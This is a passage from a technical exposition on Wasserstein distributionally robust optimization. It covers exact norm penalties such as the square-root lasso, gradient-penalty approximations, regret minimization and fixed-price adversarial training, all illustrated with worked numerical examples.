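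Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, derive it from the dual formula. Write a data point as z = (x, y), with inputs x and output y, and let β = (θ, −1). The residual is r = ⟨β, z⟩ = ⟨θ, x⟩ − y and the loss is r². Moving z by Δ changes the residual by ⟨β, Δ⟩. Over moves of length 1, the largest such change is the dual norm ‖β‖_*, so a move of length t can add up to ‖β‖_*t to the size of the residual. The inner problem of the dual is then to maximize over t ≥ 0

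(|r| + ‖β‖_*t)² − λt² = r² + 2|r|‖β‖_*t − (λ − ‖β‖_*²)t².

If λ is below ‖β‖_*², the expression grows without limit. If λ is above it, the best move has length t = |r|‖β‖_*/(λ − ‖β‖_*²), and the dual function is

λr²/(λ − ‖β‖_*²).

Let M be the mean squared residual on the training data. The robust risk is the smallest value of λρ² + λM/(λ − ‖β‖_*²) over λ > ‖β‖_*². With s = λ − ‖β‖_*², this becomes

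M + ρ²‖β‖_*² + sρ² + M‖β‖_*²/s.

The last two terms are smallest at s = √M·‖β‖_*/ρ, where they add up to 2ρ‖β‖_*√M. The sum is a perfect square:

R_ρ = (√M + ρ‖β‖_*)².

Suppose the residuals are 1 and 7, ‖β‖_* = 2 and ρ = 0.5. Then the mean squared residual M is 25, and the robust risk is (5 + 1)² = 36. At the best λ, a point with residual r moves a distance ρ|r|/√M, so the two points move by 0.1 and 0.7, and the mean squared distance is 0.25, or ρ². Both residuals grow by a factor of 1.2, to 1.2 and 8.4, and their mean square is 36. This worst case is an ordinary data set close to the original, unlike the worst case under W₁, which puts a tiny amount of mass far away.

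Taking a square root does not change which θ is best, so the learner can minimize √M + ρ‖β‖_*. If the distance between two data points is the largest difference in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, here ‖θ‖₁ + 1, and the 1 does not affect the choice of θ. The problem is then the square-root lasso, an established method that tends to set many weights to zero. Its penalty weight is the radius ρ, so any rule for choosing one also sets the other. Blanchet and colleagues point out that a suitable weight does not depend on the noise variance, which is an advantage in practice.

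The ordinary lasso instead adds c‖θ‖₁ to M, and ridge regression adds c‖θ‖₂². Neither sum equals the robust risk, which contains the term 2ρ‖β‖_*√M and so penalizes a given norm more when the model fits badly.

### The ground norm and the cost of changing labels

The penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures distance between data points, often called the ground norm. Suppose θ = (3, 4) and only the inputs can move. If distance is the largest coordinate change, changing both inputs by the same amount counts as no more distance than changing one, so the adversary changes both and the norm in the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If distance is Euclidean, the norm is 5. If distance is the sum of the coordinate changes, the adversary does best by changing only the input with the larger coefficient, so the norm is 4.

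The penalty also depends on how heavily the transport distance weights changes in the output. Blanchet and colleagues make this weight infinite, which replaces ‖β‖_* with ‖θ‖_* and recovers the familiar penalties exactly. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because every distribution in the ambiguity set then has exactly the outputs recorded in the training data. Under W₁ they also allow a finite weight κ, with distance ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|. By duality, the regression penalty becomes ρL·max(‖θ‖_*, 1/κ), where L is now the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the residual. Shrinking ‖θ‖_* below 1/κ doesn't reduce the penalty further, because the worst case then comes from changing the outputs.

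In classification, y is 1 or −1, the margin is m = y⟨θ, x⟩, and κ is the cost of flipping a label. If flipping costs infinitely much and the inputs can move anywhere, the W₁ robust risk for both logistic regression and support vector machines is the training loss plus ρ‖θ‖_*. With a finite κ, the adversary has the extra option of flipping a label, and the penalty changes. For logistic regression, with loss log(1 + e^(−m)), flipping the label of a point with margin m raises its loss by exactly m. The result of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues then simplifies to

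R_ρ = training loss + min over λ ≥ ‖θ‖_* of { ρλ + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − κλ) }.

If every correctly classified point is within distance κ of the decision boundary, the sum vanishes at λ = ‖θ‖_*, leaving the usual norm penalty. Otherwise, confident correct predictions add to the penalty. Suppose there are 20 points, ‖θ‖_* = 2, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.1. One point has margin 5 and the rest have margins below 2. Flipping the confident point's label uses 0.05 of the budget and raises the average loss by 5/20 = 0.25. Moving inputs uses the other 0.05 and adds 0.1. The total increase is 0.35, compared with 0.2 from the norm penalty alone.

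The standard support vector machine penalizes the squared Euclidean norm, which no such robust problem reproduces. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every radius, some weight on the squared norm gives the same solution. The two methods can therefore train the same model, but the value of the squared-norm objective is not the robust risk, and the robust risk's guarantee does not apply to it.

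### Larger exponents and other measures of risk

When p > 1, sending a little mass very far uses up a disproportionate share of the allowed transport. For the point with margin 3 and radius 0.1, the best W₂ strategy sends 0.0625% of the mass a distance of 4. This raises the average hinge loss by 0.00125, while the norm penalty is 0.1, or 80 times as much, so the bound still holds but is far from exact.

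Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study convex losses ℓ(⟨β, z⟩) on an unbounded space. They show that for p > 1, the robust risk equals the training loss plus a constant times ρ‖β‖_* for all data, radii and parameter sets only if ℓ is a straight line or an absolute value, possibly shifted. These losses have the same steepness everywhere, so the adversary can add the full penalty to the training loss by moving every point a distance ρ. Least absolute deviations regression therefore has the same norm penalty for every p.

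Other losses can have an exact penalty inside a root, as squared loss does. For p > 1, Wu and colleagues show that

sup E_Q[ℓ^p] = ( (E_{P_n}[ℓ^p])^(1/p) + ρ‖β‖_* )^p

when ℓ is a hinge in either direction, an absolute value with or without a flat zone around its minimum, or an absolute value plus a positive constant. With p = 2, this covers the squared hinge loss. They also prove that, for integer p, no other nonnegative convex Lipschitz function works, apart from multiples of these.

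Quantile regression uses the check loss, which weights each unit of error by α when the prediction is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. Although these two slopes differ unless α = ½, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves an exact norm penalty for p > 1. The equality appears only after minimizing over the intercept, and the check loss is the only convex loss for which this works.

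The limiting case p = ∞, in which each point may move by at most ρ, shows why the intercept matters. For a model with intercept b, the robust check loss equals the ordinary check loss at intercept b − (2α − 1)ρ‖β‖_*, plus 2α(1 − α)ρ‖β‖_*. Minimizing over b therefore gives the ordinary minimum plus a norm penalty. But for α = 0.9, the robust model's intercept is 0.8ρ‖β‖_* higher than the penalized model's, so a guarantee for the robust minimum applies to the robust model, not the penalized one.

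Wu and colleagues also cover risk measures other than the average loss. Conditional value-at-risk at level α is the average of the worst 1 − α share of losses. For absolute residuals, their formula gives a penalty of ρ‖β‖_*/(1 − α)^(1/p) under W_p. At α = 0.9, this is 10ρ‖β‖_* under W₁ and about 3.2ρ‖β‖_* under W₂, because the adversary uses the whole budget on the worst tenth of the data. The worst-case variance of a linear function under W₂ is (standard deviation + ρ‖β‖_*)².

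### What equality does for the guarantee

If the penalized objective equals R_ρ(f) for every model in the class, any guarantee for the robust risk also holds for the penalized objective, with the same radius, probability and error terms.

The exact guarantees of Azizian and colleagues and of Le and Malick assume a compact data space, while norm penalties are usually exact only on an unbounded one. The guarantee still holds for the penalized objective because an upper bound on the robust risk is enough. If P is supported on a compact set, the penalized objective is at least the robust risk on that set, which is at least the true risk with high probability. The resulting bound may be looser.

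Linear models also have a more direct guarantee. For W₁ and Lipschitz losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained a radius of order 1/√n by restricting the weights. Wu and colleagues obtained the same rate by a different argument. A linear model uses the data only through ⟨β, z⟩. As Q ranges over the Wasserstein ball, the distribution of ⟨β, z⟩ ranges over exactly a one-dimensional Wasserstein ball of radius ρ‖β‖_*. The guarantee therefore holds if this one-dimensional ball contains the true distribution of ⟨β, z⟩.

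For 10,000 points from the ten-dimensional cube, a W₁ ball needed a radius of at least 0.33 to contain P, whereas for a model that uses a single coordinate, the corresponding one-dimensional distance averages about 0.003.

Wu and colleagues assume that P has light tails, that the parameters are bounded, and that ‖β‖_* stays above some positive number. They need the last assumption because a small norm shrinks the one-dimensional ball. They set ρ to the one-dimensional sampling error divided by the smallest norm in the class, so lowering the smallest norm from 1 to 0.1 makes the radius ten times as large.

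For a fixed classifier this is stricter than necessary, since halving β also halves the sampling error on the line. In regression with fixed outputs, however, the problem does occur at θ = 0. This model always predicts 0, and its penalty ρ‖θ‖_* is zero at every radius. With absolute loss, its robust risk is therefore the training average of |y|, which falls below the true average on about half of all samples. If the outputs can move too, the penalty uses the norm of (θ, −1), which is at least 1 when distance is Euclidean.

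Wu and colleagues first prove the bound for a fixed β and then apply it to the trained β, but a bound for a fixed β does not cover a β that training chose from the same sample. Their later theorems cover all parameters at once, with a radius of order √(d log n / n) and an added error of order 1/n. In high dimensions this radius shrinks much faster than n^(−1/d), but it still depends on d, and the guarantee is not exact.

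The other problem is that they state the rate for every p, although it fails in general for p > 1. The proof uses a concentration inequality of Fournier and Guillin that bounds the p-th power of the distance, so it gives only a rate of n^(−1/(2p)). In the earlier example with data at −1 and 1 and a smooth loss that is flat at both, the W₂ distance between the empirical and true distributions is typically about 0.14 with 10,000 points, and a radius of order 1/√n is too small for the guarantee itself to hold.

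In some of these cases, an exact penalty still gives a guarantee. For absolute loss, the robust risk is the same for every p, so the W₁ guarantee applies to every p. For squared loss and a fixed model with nonzero error, the training root mean squared error is typically within order 1/√n of the true value, and a penalty ρ‖β‖_* of that order can be large enough to cover the difference.

### Why neural networks usually get only a bound

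The inequality R_ρ(f) ≤ training loss + ρL also applies to a neural network, but L is hard to compute. The usual substitute is the product of the weight matrices' norms, one per layer, and the steepest slope of the loss. For networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues likewise replace the robust problem with an approximation that has a convex penalty.

The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's steepest slope. A network with two ReLU units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Both of its weight matrices have Euclidean norm √2, so the product is 2, but the steepest slope is 1. Stacking ten copies still computes |x|, but the product grows to 1,024. The gap arises because the steepest direction of one layer need not feed into the steepest direction of the next.

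Even with the exact constant, the penalized risk may not equal the robust risk. The cut-off loss (z + 1)/2 is the difference of two ReLU units and rises only between −1 and 1. With a data point at 0 and a radius of 2, the penalized risk with the correct constant is 1.5, while the robust risk is 1. A network can be steepest in a small region far from the data, and the penalty is then based on a slope that the adversary cannot exploit over the whole budget. For p > 1 and a small radius, the slope near the data usually matters more than the steepest slope anywhere. A penalty on the gradient at the training points is then much easier to compute, but it is not exact.

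## When a gradient penalty only approximates the worst case

For a smooth loss and p = 2, the robust risk equals the training loss plus ρ times the root mean square of the loss gradient over the sample, with an error of order ρ². The gradient is with respect to the data, not the weights, and backpropagation computes it efficiently. The error matters most for models that fit the training data perfectly, and it can make the penalized objective lose its guarantee.

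### The expansion for smooth losses

Suppose the data can move anywhere and the gradient of f changes by at most ħ per unit of distance. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient at zᵢ (the steepest slope there), and let S be the root mean square of g₁, …, gₙ. Moving zᵢ a distance t raises the loss by at most gᵢt + ħt²/2. Under any plan with mean squared distance at most ρ², the first term averages at most ρS by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second averages at most ħρ²/2.

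For the other direction, move each point a distance ρgᵢ/S in its steepest direction, which makes the mean squared distance exactly ρ². The linear part of the loss then rises by ρS on average, and curvature can cancel at most ħρ²/2 of that. Therefore

| R_ρ(f) − (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) − ρS | ≤ ħρ²/2.

Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the same expansion from the dual formula, with ħρ² on the right-hand side. The penalized objective never exceeds the robust risk if f is convex, because curvature can only add to the adversary's gain, and it is never below the robust risk if f is concave.

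For other values of p > 1, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz, and the penalty becomes ρ times

( (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ^q )^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1).

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proposed this penalty as a general way to regularize nonconvex problems and tried it on generative adversarial networks. If two training points have slopes 1 and 7, for example, the penalty is 5ρ for p = 2. For p = ∞ every point can move by ρ, so the penalty is ρ times the average slope, or 4ρ. The penalty approaches 7ρ as p falls towards 1, because the adversary uses almost the whole budget on the steeper point.

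The size of the error also depends on p. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022) gives an error of order ρ² for p ≥ 2, but of the larger order ρ^p for p between 1 and 2. The paper's example of the slower rate is the loss z^p on the half-line z ≥ 0 with all the data at 0, where the slope is zero and the robust risk is ρ^p. This loss has infinite curvature at 0, but the slower rate doesn't depend on that. The smooth loss (1 + z²)^(p/2) − 1 has the same robust risk, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the mass very far away, where the loss grows like z^p. With p = 1.5 and ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.001, ten times ρ².

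### Models that fit the data perfectly

The robust regression formula gives the exact error for squared loss. The slope at a point with residual r is 2|r|‖β‖_*, so the first-order objective is M + 2ρ‖β‖_*√M, where M is again the mean squared residual. The robust risk is (√M + ρ‖β‖_*)², which is larger by ρ²‖β‖_*². Since ħ is 2‖β‖_*² here, this error equals the bound.

In the earlier example, with M = 25, ‖β‖_* = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the robust risk is 36 and the first-order objective is 35. If the model fits much better, with M = 0.01, the robust risk is only 1.21 and the first-order objective is 0.21, so the shortfall is still 1.

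At M = 0 the penalty vanishes. A simple example is f(z) = z² with all the data at 0. The gradient there is zero, so the penalized objective is zero at every radius ρ, but an adversary who moves all the mass by ρ raises the average loss to ρ². Any smooth, nonnegative loss has zero gradient wherever it is zero, so a model with zero training loss has no gradient penalty, however steeply its loss rises between the training points.

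A gradient penalty also doesn't distinguish between models that fit the sample perfectly. If two such regression models have ‖β‖_* equal to 2 and 10, their robust risks at ρ = 0.1 are 0.04 and 1, but both penalized objectives are 0. Models with more parameters than data points often have many perfect fits, and we use a regularizer to choose among them. In regression, minimizing √M + ρ‖β‖_* solves this problem, because it gives the exact robust solution and keeps the penalty at M = 0. For most other losses, we would need a second-order term or a search for the worst case.

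### Kinks and the variation penalty

Many common losses have kinks, where the gradient does not exist, so Gao and colleagues replace the gradient norm with the local slope, the steepest rate at which the loss can rise as we start to move away from z. For p > 1, their variation penalty is ρ times the q-norm of the local slopes over the sample. For p = 1, it is the penalty ρL_n of the previous section.

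Their equivalence theorem for p > 1 covers nonconvex losses made of smooth pieces. For finite p, it takes a radius ρ₀/√n with ρ₀ small enough. With high probability, the robust risk then differs from the training loss plus the variation penalty by order n^(−min(p,2)/2), up to logarithmic factors, for every model in the class at once. For p ≥ 2 that is 1/n, while the penalty itself is of order 1/√n. The main conditions are:

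- The gradient changes at a bounded rate within each piece, jumps by a bounded amount at a kink, and over long distances grows no faster than the distance to the power p − 1.
- The probability that P puts within a distance δ of a model's kinks is at most proportional to δ, and the kinks do not vary in too complex a way across the class.
- For finite p, the slope at every point is at least a fixed fraction of its q-norm under P, and does not exceed that norm by too much near the kinks.

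The second condition limits how many data points lie where the linear approximation fails. Let the loss be 2z, cut off at 1, on the interval [0, 1], and let p = ∞ and ρ = 0.01. If the data are spread evenly, half of them have slope 2 and the penalty is 0.01. The true gain is 0.0099, because the 1% of points just left of the kink at z = 0.5 reach the cut-off before moving the full distance. If all the data were at 0.499, the penalty would be 0.02 but the true gain would be only 0.002.

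The third condition excludes losses that are flat in one region and steep in another. Gao and colleagues apply the theorem to two-layer networks with leaky ReLU activations, which keep a small positive slope below zero. But two leaky units can cancel on one side of zero and leave the network's output flat there, so the condition restricts the weights as well as the activation.

For p = 1 the approximation can fail even at small radii. In one example from Gao and colleagues, P is uniform on [0, 1] and the loss is the square of the positive part of θz − θ + 1. With θ = 20, the loss is zero up to z = 0.95 and then rises to 1 at z = 1, where its slope is 40. At ρ = 0.005 the penalty is 0.2, but the adversary can raise the expected loss by at most 0.083, by moving the top tenth of the data to z = 1. Gao and colleagues therefore prove only a two-sided bound for p = 1. If, for every model, the slope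 of the loss is at least η times the Lipschitz constant on a fixed share of the data, then the adversary's gain is at most the penalty and at least roughly η times the penalty.

### Losing the upper bound

A penalized objective that is below the robust risk may also be below the true risk, even when the robust risk is not.

In the earlier example with data at −1 and 1 and a smooth loss that is flat at both points, a radius of about 0.18 was enough for the robust risk to be at least as large as the true risk on 95% of samples. The gradient penalty is zero at both points, so the penalized objective equals the training loss however large the radius ρ is, and it is below the true risk on almost half of all samples.

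When a model fits the sample perfectly, its gradient-penalized objective can be below its true risk at every radius. Suppose we have 50 data points with 100 inputs each, and all the inputs and outputs are independent standard normal noise. Some linear model θ fits the sample perfectly, so its gradient-penalized objective is 0 at every radius. Its true risk is 1 + ‖θ‖², which equals ‖β‖² for β = (θ, −1). The robust risk at radius ρ is ρ²‖β‖², so at a radius of 1 it equals the true risk for every perfect fit. That radius is large, but the model class is also rich enough to fit pure noise.

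### Guarantees with an error term

Gao proves bounds on the true risk for both the gradient-penalized objective and the robust risk, with an explicit error term in each. The bounds rest on a transportation-information inequality: for some constant τ, every distribution Q satisfies

W_p(Q, P)² ≤ τ KL(Q | P).

For p = 1, this condition is equivalent to P having tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, which is true of every distribution on a bounded set. The condition for p = 2 is stricter. It holds for Gaussians and other strongly log-concave densities but not for the two-point example, where shifting a small share m of the mass gives a squared distance of 4m and a divergence of only about 2m².

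Under this condition, for one fixed loss, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the true risk exceeds the training loss by at most the amount an adversary could lower the average loss by moving P within radius √(τt/n). For p = 2, that amount is at most the radius times the root mean square gradient under P, plus ħτt/n. To first order, an adversary can raise or lower the loss by the same amount, so a gradient penalty can cover a sampling error that makes the training loss too low. The two amounts differ at second order, which is one source of the error term.

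To cover a whole class, let K be the number of balls of radius 1/n needed to cover the set of parameters. Gao's radius for p = 2 is √(τ(t + log(1 + K))/n) times a correction factor that tends to 1. With probability at least 1 − 2/n − 2e^(−t), every model in the class satisfies

E_P[f] ≤ training loss + ρS + ħτ(t + log(1 + K))/n + a term of order 1/n.

This also requires that the losses and their gradients vary smoothly with the parameters, and that no model's gradient is concentrated on a few rare data points. For ten parameters in a set of diameter 1, with 10,000 data points, t = 3 and τ = ħ = 1, the radius is about 0.10 before the correction and the curvature term is about 0.01. The curvature term doubles if we replace the penalized objective with the robust risk, because the proof uses the gradient penalty as an intermediate step and so includes the approximation error twice.

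An and Gao's 2021 paper *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* extended these bounds to Lipschitz losses with kinks, to every p from 1 to 2, and to data from a Markov chain. If p > 1 and the gradient within each piece of the loss changes between two points by at most a constant multiple of their distance to the power α, the error is of order ρ^min(1+α, p), plus 2/n and terms for data near the kinks. With α = 1 and a radius ρ of order 1/√n, the ρ term is of order 1/n for p = 2 and n^(−3/4) for p = 1.5.

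Neither result helps with a class that can fit noise perfectly. For a class with as many parameters as data points, the curvature term in Gao's bound is of order ħτ log n, which does not shrink. An and Gao assume that the q-norm of the slope under P stays above some η > 0 throughout the class. Their radius is finite only if, for every model, the slopes on the sample are representative of those under P. A model with zero training loss and positive true risk violates this condition.

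If the slope S is at least some η > 0 for every model, we can absorb the error term ε into the radius. Adding ε/η to the radius raises every penalized objective by at least ε. When ε is of order 1/n, the radius stays of order 1/√n. Gao uses this step for linear models whose weight norm is bounded away from zero.

Otherwise the errors vanish only if the radius shrinks. At a fixed radius of 0.1 with ħ = 2, the gradient approximation can be off by 0.01 regardless of the sample size. An and Gao also bound the gap between the empirical and true robust risks at a small fixed radius. For p = 2 and smooth losses, part of their bound vanishes as n grows, but a term of order ρ² remains that does not appear in the exact guarantees.

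### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

With p = ∞ and fixed labels, the robust objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ sup { f(x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ }.

Minimizing the worst-case loss is called adversarial training, a standard defence against small image changes that make a classifier fail. To first order, this objective is the ordinary training loss plus ρ times the average dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. If each pixel may change by at most ρ, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives.

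For ReLU networks and a smooth classification loss, Gao and colleagues prove this equivalence up to an error of order ρ² plus a term for inputs near kinks. They do not need the radius to shrink at a particular rate with n, because no point can move farther than ρ. They also bound the gap between the adversarial risk on the sample and the adversarial risk under P, using the complexity of the class of networks, as for ordinary training, plus ρ times the complexity of the class of their slopes. Two equally complex classes of networks can therefore generalize differently under attack if the classes of their slopes differ in complexity.

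Adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation of every input, usually over several gradient steps. The penalty needs only one input gradient, although training must then differentiate through that gradient. The penalty also misses steep regions just beyond the data. For the hinge loss with weights of norm 1, a point with margin 1.02 has zero loss and zero gradient, so the penalty is zero. An adversary with radius 0.1 cuts the margin to 0.92 and raises the loss to 0.08. The penalty is reliable only when the radius is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes.

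The finite-sample guarantees for gradient-penalized networks apply in fewer cases than the expansion does. Gao works out the guarantee for a two-layer network with smooth activations, orthonormal rows in the first weight matrix and a bounded second layer. The required radius is of order √(width/n). The slope of the loss with respect to the network's output must also stay above a positive constant. Logistic loss meets this condition on bounded data, but squared loss does not when the fit is perfect.

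### Minimizing regret instead of loss

A robust model can be too cautious because it guards against distributions on which every model does badly. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, instead minimize the largest regret over the ambiguity set. The regret of a model with parameters θ under Q is E_Q[f_θ] − inf over β of E_Q[f_β], its average loss minus that of the best model for Q.

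For small ρ, the regret against a fixed competitor β is, to first order, the difference in training loss plus ρ times the q-norm of the difference between the two loss gradients. If ordinary training has a unique solution, competitors far from it have much higher training loss, so only nearby competitors matter at small radii. Their loss gradients are almost the same as the solution's, so the first-order penalty cancels. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, under smoothness conditions and for 1 < p < ∞, the regret-optimal parameters differ from the ordinary solution by less than any fixed multiple of ρ once ρ is small enough. The parameters that minimize the robust risk typically move by an amount proportional to ρ.

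For losses that are jointly quadratic in the parameters and the data, and strictly convex in the parameters, the two solutions agree at every radius when p ≥ 2. For example, when estimating a mean with squared loss, the regret of an estimate θ under Q is (θ − mean of Q)². The adversary can shift the mean by ρ in either direction, so the sample mean minimizes the largest regret, which is then ρ².

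If ordinary training has several solutions, the regret criterion favors the one whose loss gradient has the smallest worst-case difference from the gradients of the others. For least squares with redundant inputs and a bound on the weight norm, this is the solution with the smallest norm, provided that the residuals are not all zero. If the fit is perfect, the gradient differences are all zero, so the first-order rule does not select a solution.

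Kinks in the loss and large radii can make a gradient penalty differ from the exact worst case. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's newsvendor example, each newspaper costs 0.1 and sells for 2, demand is roughly 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the W₂ radius is 10.

| Method | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
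| Robust risk | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Robust regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Compared with ordinary training, minimizing the robust risk raises the lowest expected profit by only 0.21 and increases the largest regret by 2.75. The regret method leads to larger orders because running out of a cheap, high-margin product loses more money than having some left over.

Ordinary training can fail badly at a fixed radius in linear regression, where the loss is not jointly quadratic in the weights and inputs because it multiplies them together. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study least squares with several outputs when the learner's data and the target distribution differ by a W₂ distance of at most ρ. The regret of ordinary least squares is unbounded over these problems, because a small perturbation can almost eliminate the variation in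 one input and make its coefficient arbitrarily large. Minimizing the largest regret achieves the best possible rate, and so does adding ρ² times the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix to the training loss.

With a single output, that penalty is the ridge regression penalty with weight ρ². Up to a constant, it equals the second-order term ρ²‖β‖² that the gradient penalty leaves out, and it does not include the first-order term 2ρ‖β‖√M. Minimizing the robust risk also achieves the best rate with one output, but with many noisy outputs it can be worse by a factor of about the square root of the number of outputs. The noise cancels from the regret because no model can remove it, but it still affects which coefficients minimize the robust risk. In simulations with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, from 20 to 400 dimensions in total, the regret of the robust-risk solution grew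 like the square root of the dimension, while the regret of the other two methods did not grow with dimension.

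## Charging for transport instead of limiting it

A gradient penalty removes the adversary from the training problem. The soft-constrained problem keeps the adversary but replaces the limit ρ with a fixed transport price λ. The learner minimizes the soft objective

V_λ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[f] − λ W_p(P_n, Q)^p } = (1/n) Σᵢ sup over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ d(zᵢ, z′)^p ].

We can search for each point's worst perturbation separately, which makes the method practical for neural networks.

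### The radius implied by a price

Let zᵢ* be the best destination for zᵢ at price λ. The implied radius of f is the p-th root of the average of d(zᵢ, zᵢ*)^p. The moved data have an average loss of V_λ(f) plus λ times the p-th power of the implied radius. No distribution within that radius has a higher average loss, because such a distribution would also give a higher value of the soft objective than the moved data, which already maximize it. For a fixed model, the soft objective therefore gives the exact robust risk at one radius.

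For squared loss and p = 2, the dual function derived earlier gives V_λ = λM/(λ − ‖β‖²) and an implied radius of √M·‖β‖/(λ − ‖β‖²), where M is the mean squared error. With M = 1 and λ = 11:

| ‖β‖² | Soft objective | Implied radius | Robust risk at ρ = 0.1 | Soft objective + λρ² at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.100 | 1.210 | 1.210 |
| 2 | 1.222 | 0.157 | 1.303 | 1.332 |
| 11 | infinite | none | 1.773 | infinite |

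With the same penalty coefficient, an adversary can move the data 57% farther against the second model than against the first. The penalized objective is infinite whenever ‖β‖² is 11 or more, although the robust risk is finite at every radius.

Adding λρ² gives the upper bound from the duality proof, which holds for every model, penalty coefficient λ and radius ρ, and is exact at the implied radius. That radius is 0.1 for the first model and 0.157 for the second, so at ρ = 0.1 the bound is exact for the first model and 0.029 too high for the second.

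A penalty λ does not always determine a single radius. In the earlier example, the data are at −1 and 1, and the loss is 0 at −1 and 1 at 1. Suppose half the sample is at −1. Moving a point from −1 to 1 raises its loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of 4λ. If λ is above ¼, the adversary moves nothing and the implied radius is 0. If λ is below ¼, the adversary moves every point at −1 and the implied radius is about 1.41. The radii in between all correspond to λ = ¼, where the adversary's net gain is zero however many points it moves. A fixed radius removes this ambiguity by limiting how much mass can move. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* shows that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for a finite sample, there is one that splits the mass of at most one training point.

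### Why a fixed price can select a different model

The term λρ² is the same for every model, so adding it doesn't change which model minimizes the soft objective. Training with a fixed λ therefore minimizes an upper bound on the robust risk at every radius at once, but it may not minimize the robust risk itself at the radius we care about.

Suppose we have to choose between model A, with M = 1 and ‖β‖² = 2, and model B, with M = 1.10 and ‖β‖² = 1. At λ = 11, B has the lower soft objective (1.210 versus 1.222), but at ρ = 0.1, A has the lower robust risk (1.303 versus 1.320). When λ is fixed, the adversary moves the data farther if the norm is larger, so the soft objective favors the model with the smaller norm.

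A penalty of λ ≈ 16.1 would have selected A in this example. By the dual formula, minimizing the robust risk means minimizing λρ^p + V_λ(f) over both the model f and λ, so the best model also minimizes V_λ at the best λ, which here is about 16.1. Every solution of the fixed-radius problem with an optimal multiplier therefore also solves the fixed-penalty problem for some λ, but we learn that λ only by solving the fixed-radius problem.

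When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the converse also holds, so a solution of the penalized problem at a given λ also solves the fixed-radius problem at some radius. This follows because, for each z′, f(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p is convex in the parameters and λ together, and so is its supremum over z′. Kuhn and colleagues note the same joint convexity in the loss and λ.

Without convexity, a fixed penalty λ can select a model that no radius would. For example, we can add a model C with M = 1.048 and ‖β‖² = 1.5. At λ = 12, the penalized objective is 1.198 for C and 1.200 for both A and B, so the penalty selects C. But the square root of the robust risk at radius ρ is √M + ρ‖β‖, which is lower for A than for C up to a radius of about 0.118, and lower for B than for C beyond that.

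A related method, robust satisficing, chooses the penalty coefficient λ indirectly. The learner sets a target for the loss and looks for the model that keeps the soft objective at or below the target with the smallest λ. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) studies this approach with W₁. With squared distance and a target of 1.2, robust satisficing selects model C, at λ ≈ 11.84. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the satisficing solution is worse at every radius than one of two alternatives. However, *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments on well-known data sets in which satisficing generally did better than a fixed radius when cross-validation set both the target and the radius.

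A penalty coefficient λ is also harder to carry over from one problem to another than a radius. If we multiply the loss by 10, the fixed-radius problem has the same solution, but the penalty with a fixed λ becomes ten times weaker relative to the loss. A radius is a distance in the units of the data, so we can compare it with measurement error or an expected shift.

### When the price is too low

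On an unbounded space, the soft objective is finite only if the transport cost grows fast enough to offset the loss. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* defines the growth rate of a loss as

κ = limsup of [ f(z) − f(z₀) ] / d(z, z₀)^p as z moves infinitely far from a fixed point z₀.

If λ < κ, the adversary can gain without limit by moving farther, so V_λ(f) is infinite. At λ = κ, it can be finite or infinite. For squared loss, κ = ‖β‖², so setting λ = 11 caps the squared norm at 11. If the outputs can move too, κ is at least 1, so any λ below 1 makes the objective infinite for every model, whereas a fixed-radius problem still has a solution.

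The same threshold appears in control problems where an adversary disturbs a system at each time step and the costs are quadratic. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) derives an explicit solution by assuming that λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how strongly disturbances can raise future costs.

When λ is above the threshold, the soft objective may instead fail to distinguish between models that fit the data perfectly. Their loss gradients are zero at the training points, so moving a point a distance t raises its loss by at most ħt²/2. If the penalty for that move is λt² and λ ≥ ħ/2, the adversary gains nothing by making it. In regression at λ = 11, every perfect fit with ‖β‖² ≤ 11 has a soft objective of 0, and every other perfect fit has an infinite one.

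### Adversarial training with a price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) introduced the fixed-penalty method for neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They wanted adversarial training to find the worst perturbation reliably. With a fixed limit on each perturbation, the search generally has many local maxima.

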